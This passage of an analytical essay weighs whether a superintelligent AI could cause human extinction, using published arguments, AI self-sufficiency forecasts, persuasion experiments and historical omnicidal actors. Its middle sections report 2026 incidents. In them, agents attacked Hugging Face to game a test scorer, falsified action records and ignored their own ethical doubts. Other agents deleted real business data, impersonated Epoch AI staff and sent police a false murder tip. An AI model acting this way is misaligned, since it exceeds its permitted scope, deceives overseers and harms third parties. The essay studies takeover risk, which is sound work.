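| Operation without people | The plotters need a working society and would be among the dead | Impossible while people run the power stations and factories, but possible in principle once machines do |

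People have the advantage in physical control, at least at first. A superintelligent system's claimed advantages are mostly in the other three rows and in inventing methods that people don't have.

The best-known case for those advantages is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compare a war between humanity and a superintelligent system to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. They expect the system to win because it could think faster, remember more, copy itself and find strategies that no human can foresee. Kraus (2025) sets out and criticises their argument in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

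### Many copies with one aim

Training a person for skilled work takes decades and produces one skilled worker. A company that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its computers can handle. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any moment in August 2025. They put little weight on the comparison with a human population, since one copy of an AI is not much like one person. They argue that little time would probably pass between the first system able to do something and a million copies doing it.

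The danger may not depend on superintelligence. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. If they then acted together against humanity, they could win without any of them being a genius.

Copies of one system could also keep a secret better than a group of people. Suppose a plot needs 500 participants, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If they are copies of one system that always make the same choice, the chance is 99%. For real copies, the chance would fall somewhere in between, because they would do different work and receive different information.

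The copies' uniformity could also help the defenders. If investigators found a dangerous tendency in one copy, they could expect it in the others. A trick that fooled one copy would probably fool many, and a single flaw could ruin the whole plan. Members of a human conspiracy are more likely to leak its plans, but they don't all make the same mistakes.

### Doing without people

Someone who wanted to kill everyone would need other people to grow food, make equipment and supply electricity until the killing was finished. Even a person willing to die could not oversee the final stage. A machine has no biological need for food, clean air or a mild climate, so in principle it could keep operating in conditions that had killed everyone.

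At present, AI systems depend completely on people. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would stop, cooling would fail and the computers would shut down. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, proposed that forecasters should watch for the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population. She means AI systems that, together with chips, power plants, factories and robots, could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died.

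To survive without people, the machines would have to repair their own power supply and buildings, mine and purify quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those wafers into chips. In time they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from disasters such as solar storms. Cotra argues that AI systems would need to become self-sufficient in this way before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. She also thinks they might take over the world earlier and keep control while people still did some of the physical work.

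The argument assumes that the system needs to survive. A system that didn't care about its own future wouldn't have this reason to wait, but it would still need a means of killing that kept working after the system shut down. The RAND team's argument that follow-up action would be needed suggests how hard that would be.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, disagree about how soon AI could become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

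Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Cotra thinks the main problem with humanoid robots is their poor control software, which better AI would fix. Lee doubts that their bodies are good enough. Human hands can feel and grip with great precision, and a human body can work for decades and heal after small injuries. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would be of little use far from a repair shop. Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of reliable robots. He points to a company that had working delivery robots six years ago and has grown since, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

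A rough calculation shows how much depends on these assumptions. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots have been made so far. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. That would be enough to replace the low end of the human workforce if every robot still worked and did the work of one person. If each robot lasted only a year, about half of them would have worn out.

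Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If every worker in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it might take everyone else decades to restart production. Thousands of specialists know which settings each machine needs and what goes wrong when the settings are off. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on such tasks because it is profitable, and that a capable system could learn the rest by trial and error. Supply chains also reach far beyond the chip factory, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, someone has to be there to do it.

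Others expect a much faster transition. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that machines would have to replace human workers first, and names chip factories as the main difficulty. But it suggests that robots building other robots could do it in about a year. The new infrastructure would be most vulnerable to attack during that year. A year is far shorter than Lee's estimate for producing the robots alone, and a system would have to solve most of the problems he raises almost at once.

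Full self-sufficiency matters more for extinction than for takeover, because an AI that still needed human workers would have to keep some people alive. Cotra and Lee discuss a half-automated world in which people wearing cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions. If the AI needed only a few thousand workers, it might find enough volunteers or force enough people to help. But a workforce of 5,000 would be larger than the median minimum viable population for animals. If the AI kept those workers alive, and they included enough people of both sexes and had some way to raise children, it would not have caused extinction.

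An AI system that could survive without people might still be unable to defeat them in a war. Cotra describes a later stage, when machines would be better than people at every measurable physical task and every country would rely on an automated army. She thinks AI systems could then easily take over the world if they tried.

Premise 2 is therefore true of a system that depends on human labour and has only human weapons, but it would be false of one that could defeat people, find the survivors and keep running without human labour. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether anyone could build such a system, and how soon.

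### Could a system think its way past slow experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to invent technology that goes beyond existing weapons. In a story in their book, an AI called Sable escapes from its developers, improves itself and eventually builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. If a system could do this, a list of today's weapons would be a poor guide to its capacity.

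Speed is central to the argument. The switches in a computer chip work far faster than neurons, so a machine might think thousands of times faster than a person. At a thousand times human speed, a year of thought would take under nine hours. But faster thinking wouldn't make cell cultures grow or concrete set any faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares take up this objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement. They imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip takes 72 minutes and is only 2.5 times as fast. In general, if a share *w* of a project is spent waiting for the physical world, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then

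new time ÷ old time = *w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*

If waiting takes up 10% of a project's time, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster, and no increase in thinking speed can push it past ten times.

They answer that *w* isn't fixed. A clever researcher can get more from existing data, replace a slow test with a quick one, run many tests at once or build better equipment. Sometimes a researcher can skip a test by making a device that works whichever theory is right. They note that the Human Genome Project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and that scientists did most of the mapping in the last two years with improved methods. They also point out that eclipse observations didn't test Einstein's general theory of relativity until 1919, years after he proposed it, although it had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

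Both examples support the more modest claim that good reasoning can get more out of data, but only if the data contain the answer. The genome project was due to take fifteen years and took thirteen, even though its methods improved a great deal along the way. Einstein could draw on precise measurements of Mercury because astronomers had spent generations making them.

One sceptic, a computational physicist, argues that some answers can't be calculated in practice. An exact quantum simulation needs more memory with every added particle, and for all but a few atoms it would need more than the universe could hold. Scientists use approximations instead, and run experiments to check whether they are good enough. The sceptic expects any plan for world domination to need such experiments, each of which would take time, might go wrong and could alert people to the plan.

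Kraus accepts that a superintelligent system might speed up research a great deal, but thinks self-copying factories could still be very difficult to invent, especially for a system only moderately better than people. There is little evidence either way. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends assuming a certain number of AI workers, with a certain speed and certain machines available, and then estimating how long they would need to develop a given technology. Almost nobody has done this, so claims that a superintelligent system would develop new technology in days, or that it would need decades, are still largely intuition.

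Thinking faster also would not let a system test a whole takeover plan in advance. It could rehearse parts of the plan, but not the whole plan against real people who would fight back, so some faults would appear only when it was too late to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same problem in making a superintelligent system safe, which they compare to launching a space probe.

Slow research would protect people only if they used the time. A system that had to experiment for twenty years might still succeed if people didn't notice or couldn't stop it.

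### Defenders and rival systems

Kraus finds many points in the story of Sable where people could have stopped the AI. Its developers ignore warning signs and do no real safety testing. Sable steals its own weights, the numbers that determine how a system behaves, and then gets into biological laboratories. Better security might have stopped it at either point. Governments never suspect an AI of the cyberattacks or the plague it starts. Kraus thinks this is unrealistic today and would be even more so in a world used to highly capable AI. Simpler AI systems could also check the messages and outputs of more advanced ones for signs of a plot.

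Such defences would make a takeover harder, but people would have to maintain them for as long as dangerous systems exist. A story of this kind can show that a sequence of events is conceivable, but not that it is likely, because its author can always write in a stronger defence or a cleverer attack. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains that the book relies on premises it doesn't fully explain.

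Power also depends on institutions. In *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Andrea Castagna, a policy researcher in Brussels, told eWeek that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures that have developed over decades. An AI adviser may have a brilliant plan, but officials have to approve it and people have to carry it out. This protection weakens as governments and companies hand decisions to machines, which they may do just to save money or time.

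Rival AI systems might be a greater obstacle. Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligent system, and some might help people resist it. The sceptical physicist adds that systems with different aims would compete. One that expected a stronger rival to appear soon might attack before it was ready, fail, and warn everyone else. Specialised systems could also outperform a single general one at particular tasks, just as a runner, a cyclist and a swimmer would together beat the best triathlete.

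Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep any of these systems on their side, and that the systems could make a deal with one another that leaves humanity out. Kraus answers that alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

Having many AI systems would protect humanity only if enough of them were both willing to defend people and strong enough to do it. If one system were far ahead of the rest, the others might be too weak to stop it. If several were equally strong and none cared about people, they could fight a war that killed everyone, or divide the world among themselves.

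## How much of that do present AI systems show?

No superintelligent system exists, but companies now run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Their behaviour in 2026 offers some evidence on each of the RAND team's four requirements for causing extinction: the aim of causing it, physical control, persuasion and concealment, and the ability to operate without people.

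### Do any of them want to harm people?

The largest incident so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on breaking into a practice program. About 1,200 of them found a way to message one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

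OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on other AI agents to search it, and they warn that these agents made mistakes.

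Many of the attackers had impossible tasks. The test designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the practice programs have no solution of the required kind. The agents tried to trick the automatic scorer instead, and looked for information at Hugging Face about how it worked. METR's tally of motives covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents. None of the recorded motives was to harm people.

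The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a stranger for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But these doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

This is evidence of agents pursuing a task far beyond its permitted scope. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, such as if harming people had been the easiest way to finish.

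Two of the findings come closer to a lasting aim. Some agents gave up their chance of passing the test so that the group could learn something, and some passed on what they knew as their runs were ending, so the project continued after individual agents had stopped. Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier cases mostly involved single agents that altered a test or looked up answers. Her comparison is persuasive about scale and cooperation, which had grown enormously, but weaker about aims, since the agents were still trying to pass a test. Cotra also says they weren't playing a long game.

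Later incidents look similar. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes four that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, after it had mistakenly connected models to the internet during tests. In one, a model downloaded user data and deleted records from a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target.

In October, the company Trajectory Labs told AI agents to obtain the answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that owns the problem set. They posed as Epoch AI employees and sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a test page the organisation had set up. When the experimenters moved the agents to a copy of the site, some noticed and found the real one again. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали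 реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a news report. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm which model they used.

In these cases people set the goal, and the agents ignored the limits on how to reach it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. None of the incidents shows a lasting wish to harm people. A superintelligent system could kill people without one, as a side effect of something else. An agent that keeps going when it knows it should stop is a small-scale version of that problem.

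### Control over physical systems

The July agents showed considerable skill at gaining control of computers. They got into Hugging Face's servers and private records and obtained administrator rights to a piece of OpenAI's infrastructure. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that the agents had taken control of a large part of OpenAI's systems. In one of the Anthropic incidents, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and real systems installed it.

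METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. But the agents also made poor decisions. One predicted a wave of computer resets and persuaded others to hurry, but nothing happened at the predicted time. More seriously, the whole project rested on a false belief that the scorer would check how the agents had got their answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never put in place.

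The systems they broke into held software and data. None controlled a weapon, a chemical plant or a power station, the kind of control RAND meant. Breaking into a system that did might take similar skills, but the attacker would also have to operate unfamiliar machinery and keep the staff from shutting it down.

Robots could one day provide more physical reach. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out that millions of robots are already in use, counting self-driving cars and drones. If many of them shared a security flaw, an attacker could take them over together. They describe a scenario in which hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, putting at direct risk the million people who live or work in the area, or about one in 8,200 of the world's population. Their paper is about AI that can do any intellectual task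 a person can, and they say many problems remain before general-purpose AI models for robots become practical.

### Persuasion

Present systems come closest to the assumed capacity in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something unrelated. The table shows how much further each kind of persuader moved people's ratings than the unrelated chat did.

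| Persuaders | Number | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 models | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

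The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without those limits and about 12 with them, and inaccurate claims were linked to persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The experiments therefore suggest that people struggle to evaluate large numbers of claims, which a machine can produce very easily, not that AI has found arguments people can't resist.

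The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A new donation test, about four and a half months after the first, detected no effect from either.

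A plot against humanity would require much more of people. They would have to do dangerous and probably illegal things for months, while friends, colleagues or the police gave them reasons to stop. In the experiments, paid volunteers communicated with strangers by text, with at most a pound at stake. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add up to a larger effect.

### Concealment

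METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of those cases involved both overreach and deception. The list covers only known cases, so it can't show how often agents deceive people.

In the July incident, at least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some of it. The falsifications investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer and rarely considered hiding from people.

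The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so their silence supports the argument that copies of one system would be less likely than human conspirators to give a plot away. But the agents left behind tens of thousands of messages. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have hidden better if they had been trying to fool human investigators. That is plausible, but the incident didn't test whether they could.

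Other agents have deceived people directly. Hindustan Times reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions in which models used social engineering (tricking people into giving help or access), 17 of them by Mythos 5. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

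These were short deceptions, and their targets could check the facts. To cause extinction, a system would have to hide a large physical project from many suspicious people for as long as the project took.

### Running without people

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By then, all eleven of the agents METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs. The attack faded, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. One of them assumed the server was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model. Although the agents had broken into another company, they had no way to keep themselves running.

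A system that could copy itself to other computers would be harder to switch off. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the skills this would take. The best models of the time could rent computers and copy model files from weakly protected systems, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that kept working. Today's models are much better at most computer work, so they would probably score higher.

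Even perfect scores would leave most of the problem unsolved, because every copy of the AI would still depend on people for power, cooling and chips. Cotra assumes this dependence in her near-term warning. In August 2026 she predicted that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could be very dangerous, but it would run on the company's computers, which people would still have to maintain.

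### People who use AI

Comparing people with AI leaves out people who use AI. An AI might give someone who wants to kill on a huge scale the skill or the helpers they lack. That combination could be more dangerous than the person alone or a capable AI with no motive to kill.

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, which tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus. The 153 participants had either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, so a modest benefit is possible.

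The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. It also tested beginners, and experts might use AI quite differently. Completing these tasks would still fall far short of creating a disease that could reach every isolated community.

The July incident suggests that AI might also help a person with few accomplices by supplying hundreds of cooperating agents. But OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for that test, and METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An ordinary customer would have to get past them, unless someone stole a model or released one without such filters. Vermeer and colleagues also expect the damage from an attack to depend on who is behind it. Their worst robot scenarios involve states or groups with similar resources, and they list no catastrophic outcome for a lone attacker.

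*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts possible disasters by who intends to kill: no one, states, other institutions, individuals or the AI itself. The paper uses "omnicide" more loosely than usual, to include unintended killing and disasters that leave a few survivors.

They illustrate the categories with stories. In the story where no one intends to kill, robots become the main producers and consumers, their infrastructure replaces farmland, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments give drones fixed rules for retaliation, and a minor border violation grows into a world war. In the story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after reserving a vaccine for its own staff, then fails to negotiate a peace. In the story about individuals, people begin by committing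 atrocities in simulated worlds for fun, and a wish to destroy humanity becomes more common.

The stories show that a disaster could happen in many ways, but not how likely any of them is. The first three depend on robots that can do most human work, which don't exist yet. Those three stories end with most or almost all people dead, which may not be enough for extinction. If a disaster fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first one on their list, and AI is last. A war that a state started and a hostile AI finished would therefore be assigned to the state, so the categories can't be used to tell whether people or AI are the greater danger.

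The finding that present systems have no wish to harm people is little reassurance, because only one of the taxonomy's five categories requires an AI that wants to kill. In the other four, the motive comes from people or there is no motive.

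## Why has no person or state caused extinction so far?

There are three possible explanations, and more than one may be true. Perhaps nobody had the means to cause extinction. Perhaps nobody with the means wanted to. Or perhaps someone had the means and might well have used them, on purpose or by mistake, but by luck it didn't happen.

These explanations matter for premise 5 of the reply, which extends the human record to a superintelligent system. If people have not caused extinction because they lacked the ability, their record is no evidence about whether an agent with that ability would cause it.

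If no one has caused human extinction because people were unwilling to, the historical record is evidence only of human restraint. Nearly everyone wants to live, cares about someone else and depends on other people. A superintelligent AI might have none of these reasons to hold back. Its makers might be able to give it others, but they would need evidence other than the human record to show that they had succeeded.

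If humanity has avoided extinction through luck, the danger has always been greater than its survival suggests. A superintelligent system would add to that danger, and past luck would not protect people from it.

The best-supported explanation is that no person or state has had the means, since no weapon that people are known to have could kill everyone. Luck does more to explain why past crises did not lead to nuclear war than why humans still exist, because such a war would probably have left survivors. But people can lack the means for extinction because they never wanted them. A state that badly wanted a weapon able to kill everyone could have spent decades trying to develop one.

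### Why would a state want a doomsday weapon?

In a radio discussion in February 1950, the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs could spread enough long-lasting radioactivity to kill everyone on Earth. He imagined a country losing a war and threatening to destroy the world unless its enemies stopped.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, developed the idea of a Doomsday Machine in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). The machine would destroy all human life automatically if its computer detected that an enemy had crossed a stated line. Kahn thought a good deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine would be frightening, but nobody could control it once it had been set off, and a single failure would kill everyone. Kahn reported that almost everyone rejected the idea, except some scientists and engineers who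 thought only about making deterrence as strong as possible.

A doomsday weapon is useful only as a threat. Using it would gain its owner nothing, and an arsenal that can ruin an enemy's country is already a powerful deterrent. Torres (2016) similarly argues in *Agential Risks* that states mostly use violence to defend or expand their territory, and that human extinction would defeat both purposes. There is no public evidence that any state has built a doomsday weapon.

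This is good evidence that governments don't want extinction, but it doesn't show that they would avoid every step towards it. Torres points out that a state hoping to win a nuclear war would have to judge how many missiles it could fire without causing a disastrous nuclear winter, and it might judge wrongly. Automation adds another danger. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) describe how terrorists might feed false signs of an attack to a nuclear early-warning system. They are particularly concerned about "Dead Hand" systems, which are meant to retaliate even if a country's leaders are dead. Someone could exploit such a system to start a war even if the state that built it didn't want one.

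### Who might want everyone dead?

Torres argues that anyone who set out to cause extinction would have to place little value on their own survival and want every other person to die. Few people meet both conditions. A suicide bomber, for example, usually dies for a group that the bomber hopes will survive. A shorter article, *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016), gives the example of the Irish Republican Army, which wanted to reclaim Northern Ireland and would not have achieved that by killing everyone.

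*Agential Risks* identifies five kinds of agent that might deliberately cause an existential catastrophe: superintelligent machines, individuals with unusual private motives, radical environmentalists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The list includes agents who don't want extinction, because an existential catastrophe can leave survivors. Rogue states are included mainly because one might impose a permanent world dictatorship.

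Torres found no notable group that had combined suicide with the wish to kill everyone else, but warned that one could still appear. Some religious groups have met one of these two conditions. In 1997, 39 members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves because they expected to board an alien spacecraft after death. Other groups have wanted to destroy a corrupt world but expected some people, usually themselves, to survive.

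Radical environmentalists differ just as much. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* lists the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement among those willing to end the world but lacking the technology, though Torres writes that the movement rejects violence and coercion. By contrast, Kallenborn and Ackerman write that a group called RISE sought to kill everyone except a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, who would then repopulate the Earth.

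There is also a philosophical argument for extinction. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of ethics is to minimise suffering. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that this seems to require destroying humanity, since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. Someone could accept that conclusion instead, but Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen any violent group explicitly adopt it.

Individuals are harder to rule out. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting would have pressed a doomsday button if they had had one. This is a guess, and killing schoolmates is very different from killing everyone, including one's own family. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that among 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that humanity should be exterminated. That is easier to believe, though nobody has counted these people, and those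 who want extinction may not attempt it.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) sorts dangerous agents by whether they want to kill a large share of humanity, destroy civilisation, start an apocalyptic war or cause human extinction. Separating these aims prevents the common mistake of counting every group with a violent vision of the end of the world as evidence that people want extinction.

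### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo illustrates this. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about the apocalypse and that he would emerge from it as a new Christ. After losing a parliamentary election, the cult turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands.

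Asahara wanted a world war, and the cult taught that its own members and others with "great karma" would survive, so it was planning a global catastrophe rather than extinction. But the cult showed very little restraint. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, describes its biological weapons programme as the most extensive by any non-state group discovered by then, and concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade it. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, used information from key insiders to study the cult's difficulties in making both biological and chemical weapons.

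Lack of capability therefore explains Aum's record much better than lack of intent. Kallenborn and Ackerman likewise conclude that the ambition of such groups in general has vastly exceeded their capability. They think terrorists could theoretically cause existential harm but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near to medium term.

So far, only states with a great deal to lose have come close to having the means to cause human extinction, while the most destructive aims have belonged to individuals and small groups with little power. This separation has probably protected humanity, but it isn't guaranteed to last. A superintelligent AI with a harmful goal could have both the means and the motive.

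### Helpers who can refuse

Someone who wants to kill everyone usually needs help. Kallenborn and Ackerman note that a group could currently cause existential harm much more easily than an individual could, but that in most cases all its members would have to share the motive. People may join an ordinary terrorist group out of family loyalty or a search for excitement, but these are poor reasons to join a plot that would kill their families and themselves.

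Suppose a plot needs 20 specialists, and one in every 1,000 people with the right skills would agree to join. The organiser would have to approach about 20,000 people, and any of the roughly 19,980 who refused could go to the police. An organiser who recruited only fellow believers would face fewer refusals, but might never find people with the right skills.

People can refuse to help cause extinction only if they know what they are working on. The American project to build the first atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know its purpose. A government can also threaten people who refuse.

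An AI could also replace the helpers, and the plot's success would then depend on whether the AI refused. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent refused to take part and about 700 joined in.

### How the danger grows with the number of actors

A simple sum shows why the spread of dangerous technology matters even if almost nobody wants to use it. Suppose that one capable actor in ten million would try to cause extinction in a given year. An actor may be a person, a group or a government. If *N* actors decide independently, and each has a yearly chance *q* of trying, then

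P(at least one attempt in a year) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

When *N* × *q* is small, the probability is very close to *N* × *q*. It is one in a million with ten actors and about one in ten with a million actors.

| Capable actors | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 83% |
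| 1,000,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

The third row uses a figure from the physician John Sotos's 2017 paper, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. To estimate roughly how many people might one day be able to misuse an advanced genetic technique, Sotos counted about 180,000 authors with at least five scientific publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. For nuclear weapons, he put the number of capable actors at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia.

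In Sotos's model, the median time before disaster is about 0.7/(*N* × *q*) years, where *N* is the number of actors and *q* is each actor's yearly chance of causing it. With 180,000 actors and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the median is just under 40 years. But Sotos was estimating how long a civilisation can communicate across space, and people could lose that ability without dying out. He also assumed that the first attempt always succeeds.

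Dropping that assumption changes the result greatly. Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper (2013), in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease, so about a thousand releases happen in the first year. But each disease kills only half of the population on average, the number of attackers falls along with the population, and the survivors multiply by 2% a year. The population takes 8,000 years on average to fall below 4,000.

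Nobody has measured the one-in-ten-million figure either. If the true figure were one in a billion, a million actors would give a yearly chance of about one in a thousand. The figure for people with the means might also differ from the average for all of humanity. It might be higher because someone who wanted to kill everyone could study for years to acquire the skills, or lower because of security checks and colleagues who notice odd behaviour.

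Actors don't decide independently, although the calculation assumes they do. One attempt could inspire others, or it could frighten governments into stricter controls. Defences also change, and Sotos treats them as a way to reduce the number of actors who are actually capable. But that number may keep growing. In his calculations, growth of 1% a year shortens a median wait of 600 years to about 190.

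The calculation also leaves out accidents. Torres imagines that 500 people have access to a doomsday button and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in a decade. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 99%. A 1% chance per decade is roughly one in a thousand per year, about 10,000 times the chance of a deliberate attempt assumed above. If mistakes were anywhere near that common, good intentions would offer little protection. Torres's numbers are invented, but laboratory accidents happen, and Sotos cites evidence that a flu strain preserved in a laboratory caused a worldwide outbreak in the late 1970s.

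The same arithmetic shows that a clean record reveals little about motive when few actors have the means. Suppose that ten actors, a generous estimate, had been able to cause extinction for the past 80 years. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying every year, there would still be about a 45% chance (0.999^800) that none had tried, even though these actors would be 10,000 times as dangerous as the earlier calculation assumes.

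Sotos would count machines as actors if they had the means. But a thousand copies of an AI that always made the same choice would behave like one actor, and the chance that it would try would depend on how people had built and trained it. An estimate of how likely humans are to try would be of little use unless the AI closely resembled them.

### Would a good imitation of a person be safe?

Some AI systems, called imitation learners, learn to predict what a person would do in a given situation and then do it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (*AI Magazine*, 2025), Cohen and Hutter argue that even a very advanced imitation learner would probably not cause human extinction.

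The main argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human. An advanced imitation learner would imitate people well, so it would be very unlikely to do this.

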